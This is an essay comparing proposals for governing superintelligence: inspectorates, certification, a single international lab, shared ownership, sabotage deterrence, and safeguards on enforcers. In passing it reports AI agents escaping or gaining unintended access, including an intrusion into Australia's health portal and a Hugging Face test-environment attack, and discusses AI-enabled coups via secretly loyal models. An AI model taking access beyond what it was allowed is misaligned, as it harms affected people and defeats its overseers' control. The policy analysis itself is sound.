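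The design covers only civilian AI. Trager and colleagues exclude systems that a state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes, because they expect military arms control to be slower and harder. A country could therefore keep its certificate while its defence ministry built a superintelligence. This exclusion made more sense in 2023, when they expected serious risks to appear first in the private sector, than it would in a treaty meant to last for decades.

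Trade bans also work best against countries that need the trade more than the members do. If the United States left, most of the other members would probably change their laws rather than give up American AI. Trager and colleagues accept that if a key market left, others could follow, weakening or ending the regime. It would also be hard to decide which goods to ban once programmers everywhere use AI to write code, since a car or a washing machine might contain software written by an uncertified model.

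Aviation regulators can also learn from accidents. After a Russian airliner from Sharm el-Sheikh crashed in the Sinai desert in 2015, Britain stopped flights to and from the resort's airport within days. That was probably sensible, but a regulator that withdrew a certificate only after a superintelligence had escaped would be too late.

### A single project

A joint project with a monopoly comes closest to the 1946 plan. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a single international laboratory as the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Members would prohibit all other training above a compute threshold, which the paper suggests setting at 10^24 FLOP. As with the enrichment plants, inspectors would not need to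 work out why an outsider was training a model above the threshold.

The laboratory would start with models of about GPT-4's ability and look for safer ways to achieve the same results before slowly building more capable ones. It would stop whenever it could not show that they were safe. Its computers would have no connection to the internet. Staff would undergo background checks and lifestyle monitoring, and could not do similar work after leaving. The paper suggests locating the laboratory somewhere like Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China. Members would share the benefits, beginning with scientific discoveries such as new medicines.

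*Taking control* (2023) repeats the proposal and would have world leaders and AI experts decide when further development was safe. Neither text explains how they would vote, or what would happen if the leaders thought a system was safe and the experts did not.

Cloud companies would enforce the ban inside member countries by refusing customers who wanted to train above the threshold. Members would withhold chips, designs and chipmaking equipment from countries that stayed out or broke the rules, but this would do little to stop a country that already had enough chips. Hausenloy and colleagues also concede that doing all the research in one place could slow work on safety, since different teams might try different ideas. They suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as a compromise, though each extra site would be another place to steal from.

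The paper does not address political feasibility, which is the main problem. The United States would have to merge its leading companies into a foreign laboratory and trust China not to run a secret one, much as Baruch asked the Soviet Union to hand over its uranium. Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote the paper, now prefers national bans and a coalition of countries.

A milder version of the idea is often called a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) observes that such a laboratory would not by itself remove its competitors. Governments could fund it generously and still let their own companies race. He also doubts that a project with international staff could keep its secrets. CERN never had this problem because nobody could do much harm with stolen data from particle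 physics.

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, prefers Intelsat as a model in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. Intelsat was a consortium of governments that built a global network of communications satellites. Members voted roughly in proportion to how much they invested in the network and used it, so the United States dominated at first and lost influence over time. In Forethought's version, countries with more than 1% of the investment would sit on the board, and their votes would again depend on their stakes. This would suit the United States much better than an equal vote for every country. But the Soviet Union responded to Intelsat by building a rival network, Intersputnik, and China could respond to an international AI project in the same way.

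If a joint project succeeded, its board might become the most powerful body in the world. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes how the first project to build superintelligence might quickly automate the economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building it. This is speculative, but it means that a dispute over votes in the project could become one over who rules the world.

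### Shares for everyone

Bostrom thinks the world could get some of the benefits of a joint project without creating one. Under his Open Global Investment model, one or more ordinary companies develop AGI, and people and governments everywhere can buy their shares. Each company's home government regulates it and can block a product or halt development until the company meets safety standards. That government also promises not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares.

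He calls this "basically the status quo" and does not claim great confidence in it. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 brought the industry closer to his model, because investors in many countries can now buy its shares.

Owning a share would not necessarily bring much control. In Bostrom's illustration, class A shares have one vote each, class B ten and class C a thousand, and anyone may buy class A. If a company issued a billion class A shares, 100 million class B and one million class C, each class would have a third of the votes. Class A shareholders would receive about 91% of the profits, while class C shareholders would own less than 0.1% of the shares. Bostrom would give some class C shares to the founders and might let countries buy others if they agreed to rules on responsible AI.

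He argues that his model would still be fairer than an American government project, which would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. He compares the two with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. The coefficient is about 0.96 if Americans own a project equally and nobody else owns any of it, and perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. This argument is reasonable about profits but much weaker about power, because his classes of shares could concentrate votes in far fewer hands than an American election does.

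Foreign governments could also defend themselves by regulating the company's products at home, or by seizing any of its data centres on their territory if Washington broke its promises. Bostrom also suggests a shared off switch. For example, nine countries could each hold a digital key and regularly send a signed message to the company's American data centres, which would run only while at least four messages arrived. At least six countries would have to stop sending messages to shut the data centres down. He intends this to protect investors from expropriation. The same switch could stop a dangerous training run, although the United States would have to let foreigners install it.

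A developer that broke the safety rules would answer only to its own government. Everyone else would depend on that government's judgement, as they do now. Under the export letter of June 2026, for example, a foreign shareholder in Anthropic would have kept the shares but lost the use of two of the company's models. Bostrom accepts that rivals might build their own AGI because they fear such restrictions. He hopes that a stake in the American companies would make them a little less desperate to do so.

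The promises to investors might also make the government slower to act. An order to stop training could wipe out much of a company's value, and shareholders could argue that it amounted to expropriation. Their wealth would depend on fast progress, and Bostrom wants political and economic elites among them because they would defend the company. If there were several companies, investors would also be funding a race. A single company might have time to slow down, but the government would have created a monopoly by holding back that company's competitors and waiving antitrust law.

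### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence that relies on no institution. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now at Meta. They expect a government to sabotage any foreign project that seems about to give a rival lasting dominance. If every government knows this, none will try to gain such dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that is supposed to prevent nuclear war, and think it already exists by default.

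Companies and states would still own their systems, and each government would decide for itself when a rival had gone too far. It might first spy on the rival's project and secretly sabotage its training runs. If that failed, it could attack the data centre's power supply and eventually bomb the building. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make these steps clear in advance and to put large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war.

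*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage rival projects. It recommends this over a moratorium or one country's attempt at a monopoly, and compares a CERN for AI to the Baruch Plan. The comparison is fair in that both depend on rivals giving up control to a common body, whereas sabotage doesn't require their consent. But under MIRI's draft treaty, governments would at least have agreed on a limit first, so everyone would know what would provoke an attack.

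Critics doubt that governments could monitor rivals well enough to make the threat work. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that a rival's progress is harder to track than Hendrycks and colleagues admit. Satellites, for example, would not detect a better algorithm.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a government values a world without a rival superintelligence at 3, losing to one at 0, successful sabotage at 2 (because relations suffer) and war at −10. Suppose also that sabotage succeeds unless it starts a war, which happens with probability w. The expected value of sabotage is then 2(1 − w) − 10w, or 2 − 12w.

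If the government is certain that the rival is about to succeed, doing nothing is worth 0, so it should attack whenever w is below about 17%. If it thinks the chance is one half, doing nothing is worth 1.5, and it should attack only if w is below about 4%. If it thinks the chance is less than a third, doing nothing is worth more than 2, and it should not attack even if there is no risk of war. A developer that kept its rivals guessing could therefore make a lot of progress without provoking an attack.

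A frightened government might also make the opposite mistake and attack a harmless project. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* argues that the strategy makes such miscalculations more likely and never settles into a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can do better by changing their own choice alone. The second claim is probably too strong, because whether an equilibrium exists depends on the payoffs. With a small enough risk of war and good enough information, each side could do best by holding back. The risk of miscalculation is the better objection, especially now that a government could mistake escaped AI agents for a foreign attack.

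Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, is also sceptical. He sets out the premise that the rest of the argument depends on: the first country with superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage even over opponents with nuclear weapons. A government would have little reason to risk a war over a data centre unless it believed this, and it would have to believe it early enough to act.

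Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would passively watch a rival turn a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They think governments would be tempted to attack anyway, and that the right measures could make the temptation less dangerous. Their argument is a good reason to agree on warnings and keep data centres away from cities, but a weaker reason to expect restraint, since a government can be willing to attack and still fail to deter its rival.

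Sabotage also only delays a project, because a developer with copies of its weights and spare chips could resume work in another building, perhaps a better hidden one. And the threat of sabotage is aimed at foreign projects, so it does not help a government restrain its own developers, who might lose control of a system before anyone abroad knew it existed.

### How the designs compare

Each design is scored below as if governments had adopted it roughly as proposed. "Partly" means the design would meet some of the requirement or leave out important cases.

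| Design | Legal authority | Defined limit | Detection | Power to stop | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate (OpenAI) | Yes, over projects above the threshold | Partly, as the threshold has no figure | Partly, through inspections and tracking of computing power and energy | Partly, as it could restrict release but has no stated way to force a country | Unclear, as its authors want public oversight but have no mechanism |
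| Certification (Trager and colleagues) | Yes, through national regulators, but not over military AI | Partly, as runs above 10^24 FLOP need a licence | Partly, through national regulators and audits of them | Partly, through licences at home and trade bans abroad | Partly, through a mixed board and national governments |
| Single project (Hausenloy and colleagues) | Yes, through national bans in member countries | Yes for outsiders, at 10^24 FLOP, but not for the project itself | Partly, through cloud companies and chip tracking | Partly, as members can stop projects at home but only withhold chips from outsiders | Unclear, as they do not say who would control the project |
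| Shared ownership (Bostrom) | Yes, for the host government | No, as he leaves it to the host government | Partly, through the host government's oversight | Yes in the host country, but not elsewhere | Partly, through shareholders, courts and the host government |
| Sabotage (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No | No, as each government judges for itself | Partly, through espionage | Partly, as an attack may only delay a project | No |

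## Should such power exist, and who would hold it to account?

None of the international bodies and designs compared above clearly meets the fifth requirement, that the enforcer be accountable for its own conduct. Yet a body that could stop everyone else from building superintelligence would be well placed to build it, or to let a favoured company do so. Ball's fear of an official monopoly and the objections to a single world project are both versions of this worry.

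### How an enforcer could help someone seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, point out that even a dictator depends on soldiers to fight for him and civil servants to run his government, and that they can bring him down by refusing. AI that outperformed the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and cyberattacks could remove this check. An AI workforce might obey one leader absolutely, someone might train a model to serve him secretly while other people used it, or a few officials might have exclusive access to some capabilities. Forethought, which published the research, considers leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely plotters.

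An enforcer could make exclusive access much more likely. If it banned training above some limit but exempted its own government's projects, that government would have a legal monopoly. Davidson and colleagues recommend instead that several groups share access to frontier systems and that governments buy critical AI from several independent suppliers. A single official laboratory would conflict with these recommendations, but they would be compatible with an inspectorate that held everyone to the same limit.

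A government could misuse an enforcer without planning a coup. In Mounk's interview *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, Ball explains that American officials can often lawfully buy and analyse data about citizens. The cost of paying analysts has protected most people, but AI agents could cut that cost to almost nothing. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was partly about the company's refusal to allow mass domestic surveillance. If the government had also been able to refuse permission for training, Anthropic would have risked its next model as well as its contracts.

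The export letter of June 2026 suggests how such decisions might be made. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the government's testing centre was only peripherally involved, and that the outcome depended on "a war of influence" among people the president listens to. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, add that the White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release, and that informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. They cite two legal scholars who consider this "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than regulation under a statute. This is an argument for creating a proper enforcer, because enforcement may otherwise be improvised.

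Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, thinks Amodei's proposed regulator would be the plan's single point of failure. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but not at all about controlling the officials who could shut it down. This is a little unfair, because Amodei would require blocking to follow a defined administrative process, and in June he asked for protections against political favouritism. But he has not said what the process would be. He also suggests giving the power to CAISSI, whose staff were reporting to the White House in November.

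### Capture by the largest companies

Regulatory capture means a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Critics accuse Anthropic of seeking this by asking for rules that are too heavy for its smaller rivals and rules that are too light on itself.

In August 2026 David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, attacked a proposal by Demis Hassabis for an AI equivalent of FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. Sacks called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he expected that models would wait in line for tests while China went ahead, and that the system would become "pure regulatory capture".

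Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) complains more specifically that legislation Anthropic circulated in Congress defined frontier models as those trained with 10^25 FLOP. Today's frontier models use about 10^27, and California and New York law sets the threshold at 10^26. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million and one of 10^27 about $1.4 billion, using the chips in the earlier example at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. If compliance cost $5 million, it would add more than a third to the cost of the smaller run and less than half a percent to that of the larger.

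There is also a good safety reason for a low threshold, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. We therefore can't tell from the number alone whether Anthropic wanted to burden its competitors. Congress could keep the low threshold and have the government pay for small companies' tests. If Anthropic opposed that, the accusation would be much more convincing.

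The second accusation is that Anthropic's October bill gave the government too little power. According to Politico's description, quoted in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026), officials could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A developer could argue that a model that merely helps design a dangerous successor poses no imminent risk. Amodei's November principles would let an agency act earlier, but they are not yet a bill.

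Both accusations could be true, since the same law could be expensive for a start-up and easy for a large company to satisfy. The companies are also designing their own regulator. Görgen reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been meeting since July about a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. It would define how companies report incidents. In September OpenAI published its own reporting protocol with a list of incidents that omitted its agent's intrusion into Australia's health portal.

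Many people who worry about capture still want regulation. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes rules that change companies' incentives but objects to trusting Amodei with so much power. Ramzanali and Lenhart propose a new expert agency that would also promote competition and protect personal data. An agency with such a wide remit would probably be harder for a few AI developers to capture, though it would have less time for superintelligence.

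### Would a ban add much to the power of the state?

In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI responds to the fear that banning superintelligence would lead to tyranny. It argues that governments can already ban dangerous technologies, as they did with chemical weapons, and that nuclear arms treaties did not make them totalitarian. MIRI says one more ban would matter greatly to the AI industry but would be "a drop in the bucket" for the state. It also wants treaties to forbid both governments and companies from building superintelligence, so that nobody gains a monopoly.

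This is a good defence of a ban that binds governments, but not of a scheme like Trager and colleagues' certification, which leaves out military AI. It also depends on acting soon. MIRI says a ban need not be very invasive today because frontier training requires so many specialised chips, but thinks that in ten years a laptop might be enough if chips and algorithms keep improving. A government enforcing a ban then would have to monitor ordinary people's computers.

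Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the book, defends lawful force because people can predict it and avoid it by obeying the rules, whereas private violence can come from anyone at any time. He also thinks private violence, such as the firebomb thrown at Sam Altman's house in April 2026, would not stop superintelligence. If any one executive or company disappeared, others would buy the same chips and carry on, so he argues that only a rule that applied everywhere could work. He accepts that his treaty has a drawback, and in a statement reproduced in *Eliezer had a response on twitter to the criticism* he invites honest opponents to argue that it is "not worth its cost in force".

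His argument supports an enforcer only if its actions are predictable. Anthropic could not have predicted the June letter, because the government had not announced any limit. Under MIRI's own draft treaty, the limits would be public, but each member would decide when an emergency justified an attack, and those decisions would be considerably harder to predict than the limits.

Whether an enforcer is worth having depends on how much it changes the risk of losing control of AI and the risk that a company or government uses AI to seize power. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that these risks are 10% and 3% without an enforcer, and 4% and 6% with one. If the two outcomes are equally bad and can't both happen, the enforcer lowers the total risk from 13% to 10%. But if it raised the risk of a seizure to 10%, the total would be 14% and the world would be better off without it. Whether an enforcer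 should exist can therefore depend on the safeguards placed on it. An enforcer might even reduce the risk of a seizure, if it stopped a company from getting far ahead of everyone else.

### Doing without a special enforcer

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the idea that superintelligence needs its own institution. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they accept that AI may eventually matter as much as electricity, but expect this to take decades because organisations are slow to change how they work. They also distinguish capability from power, arguing that even a very capable model can do only what its access to the world allows, and that people can limit this access.

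They oppose restricting advanced AI to a few trusted developers, because this would concentrate power and a single leaked model could undo the restriction. They would rather make society better able to withstand attacks and recover from failures. For example, email providers can block fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them, and software companies can use AI to find vulnerabilities before criminals do. Governments would support this with incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and research on risks. Existing regulators would deal with AI in their own fields.

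Ball would also rely mainly on existing institutions. In his interview with Mounk, he says markets encourage development, liability makes companies take care, and legislators can fill the remaining gaps with narrow laws once they have seen actual harms. He argues that any AI law contains assumptions about the technology that will soon be out of date. The EU's compute threshold is a fair example, since it doesn't count the extra thinking time that makes newer models more capable.

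The Hugging Face attack partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because better isolation of the test environment might have prevented it. But it also shows that a model can gain access that nobody meant to give it. Their point about slow adoption is weakest for AI companies. A hospital may take years to reorganise its work around a new model, but Anthropic already has Claude write most of its code.

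The main disagreement is about whether people will get a second chance after a serious failure. Resilience, liability and narrow laws all improve after something has gone wrong. If failures stay survivable, relying on them is probably the better approach, and it avoids creating a dangerous new power. But if MIRI is right that the first failure to control a superintelligence could kill everyone, there might be nobody left to learn from it. Better security and incident reporting would be useful either way, so governments can improve them before the disagreement is settled.

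### Who may decide for everyone?

Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argues that a democratic process would begin by deciding whether to build such AI at all: "No one voted for this." Nobody voted for most other technologies either, but people who disliked them could usually avoid their worst effects, whereas an escaped superintelligence could harm people who had never used AI.

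Several polls suggest that the public wants restraint. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 and reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should either never be developed or not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. In a random sample of that size, the margin of error on the 64% figure is about two percentage points, so chance cannot explain the gap between the two figures.

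The wording may explain some of it, since "unregulated" sounds bad and "proven safe" sounds good when the question doesn't mention the downsides of requiring proof. The 64% also combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would accept superintelligence from a careful developer.

Two other polls asked different questions. In January 2025, YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for the campaign group ControlAI, and 60% supported outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans. Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults that spring, and 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop it as quickly as possible. Gallup's question is the fairest of the three because it mentions that rules could slow development, but keeping safety rules is much less restrictive than prohibiting superintelligence.

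These figures don't show which body people would trust to enforce a limit, or whether they would still want one if it delayed new medicines or let China take the lead. The November midterms don't answer these questions either. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, voters sent a message that they were "unhappy about AI". But they were choosing between candidates on many issues, and someone unhappy about losing a job to AI may have no view on superintelligence.

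Any American vote would also leave out nearly 96% of the world's people. Amodei told CBS in September that he might accept joint oversight by the right combination of democratically elected governments. According to The News International's *Dario Amodei reveals who he would trust with control over AI* (2026), his reason is that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a company could. His coalition would have a better claim to decide than Anthropic or the White House, but it would exclude China, whose consent any worldwide limit needs.

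About four-fifths of humanity lives outside the United States and China. These people share the risk, and some have already been affected, as the Australian break-in shows. They also have little confidence in the two governments that could end this risk. In a spring 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 37% of people trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, 27% trusted China, and 53% trusted the EU, which has no frontier developer.

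International courts offer these countries little help. The United States tested 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958. In 2014 the islands' government brought cases against all nine nuclear-armed states for failing to negotiate disarmament. Only three of the nine had accepted the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction, and in 2016 the court dismissed those cases because it found no legal dispute to decide.

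Governments could do better by writing rights for these countries into an agreement. The agreement might entitle any member to be told promptly of an incident on its territory, or to request an inspection that the host could not veto. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on guidelines and verification. Kenya and Singapore have such institutes, but most countries do not and would need help to take part.

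Giving more countries a vote might not lead to more restraint. Many poorer governments want better access to AI and might oppose a limit that seemed to keep them behind. An enforcer that ignored these governments would be easier to set up, but they would have less reason to obey it.

### Who could certify that a ban should end?

The Statement on Superintelligence would lift its prohibition only after scientific consensus and public buy-in. Somebody would have to decide how much agreement is enough. If governments asked the UN's 40-member scientific panel and required 90% of its members to agree that a project was safe, five dissenters could block it. A government that got five loyal members appointed would then have a veto. Under a simple majority rule, 21 members could approve a project that the other 19 thought might kill everyone.

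It also matters whether the experts decide or only advise. In November 2020 a panel of outside advisers reviewed aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, for the FDA. The FDA asked whether, given all the data, the one positive trial could count as primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten advisers voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes. The FDA approved the drug seven months later, and three of the advisers resigned. A government eager for superintelligence could override a scientific panel in the same way. A law could prevent this by giving the panel the power to refuse permission, while letting only elected politicians grant it.

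Public buy-in could mean a referendum. In 2005, 55.7% of Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops. Parliament has since decided how long it lasts, extending it several times. No comparable vote exists worldwide. The nearest substitute might be to require every member country's legislature to approve ending a ban, which would give each one a veto. A rule requiring approval from most countries, representing most of the world's people, would be harder for a single government to block.

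### Safeguards on an enforcer

The June export letter is a useful test of the main safeguards because it was a real order to a frontier developer, issued with almost none of them.

| Safeguard | What it would have meant in June 2026 | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | The order lapses on a set date unless officials renew it with current evidence | Officials renew it out of habit |
| Judicial review | Anthropic can quickly ask a judge whether the evidence justified the order | The judge defers to the government on national security |
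| Divided powers | The Commerce Department can act only if an independent body confirms the danger | The president controls both |
| Published reasons | Outsiders can judge whether the jailbreak was serious | Officials withhold too much as sensitive |

Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, a proposal for compulsory vetting, would put a time limit on any decision to block a model and make it reversible where possible. Setting a deadline for the regulator to finish testing needs more care. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework that would let developers release a model if the government missed its deadline for testing it. Such a rule protects a company from an idle or hostile regulator, but it lets dangerous models through if the regulator has too few staff. For the most dangerous training runs, it would be safer to keep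 the model blocked and let the developer ask a court to hurry the regulator.

Fixed terms give officials some independence only if the president cannot dismiss them early. Congress gave the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau a five-year term and limited the grounds for removal. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could fire the director at will.

Judges need to hear both sides. The American court that approves secret surveillance usually hears only from the government. Between 1979 and 2012 it rejected 11 of more than 33,900 applications, although officials changed some of the others to satisfy it. A court reviewing orders to AI developers could also hear secret evidence, but the developer's lawyers, or independent ones with security clearance, should be there to challenge it.

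Dividing powers makes abuse harder but can prevent justified action. Suppose a single body would approve 90% of justified orders to stop and 20% of unjustified ones. If three such bodies decided independently and all had to agree, they would approve only 0.8% of unjustified orders, but only 73% of justified ones. If only two had to agree, they would approve about 10% of unjustified orders and 97% of justified ones, which is better than a single body on both counts. The advantage disappears if one person appoints all three and they vote alike.

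A government laboratory would need similar checks, since it could be exempt from the rules it imposed on others. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts binding authority over new training runs. Either the leaders or the technical staff could trigger an emergency pause, and whistleblowers would have legal protection. The staff's power to stop work matters most if the leaders themselves plan to misuse the system.

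Publishing the reasons for an order is the easiest safeguard, but those reasons may describe a weakness that criminals could exploit. Officials could give the full reasons to a court and a committee of legislators, and publish the rest. Legislators could also let an outside reviewer publicly dispute the enforcer's redactions, as METR can dispute Anthropic's.
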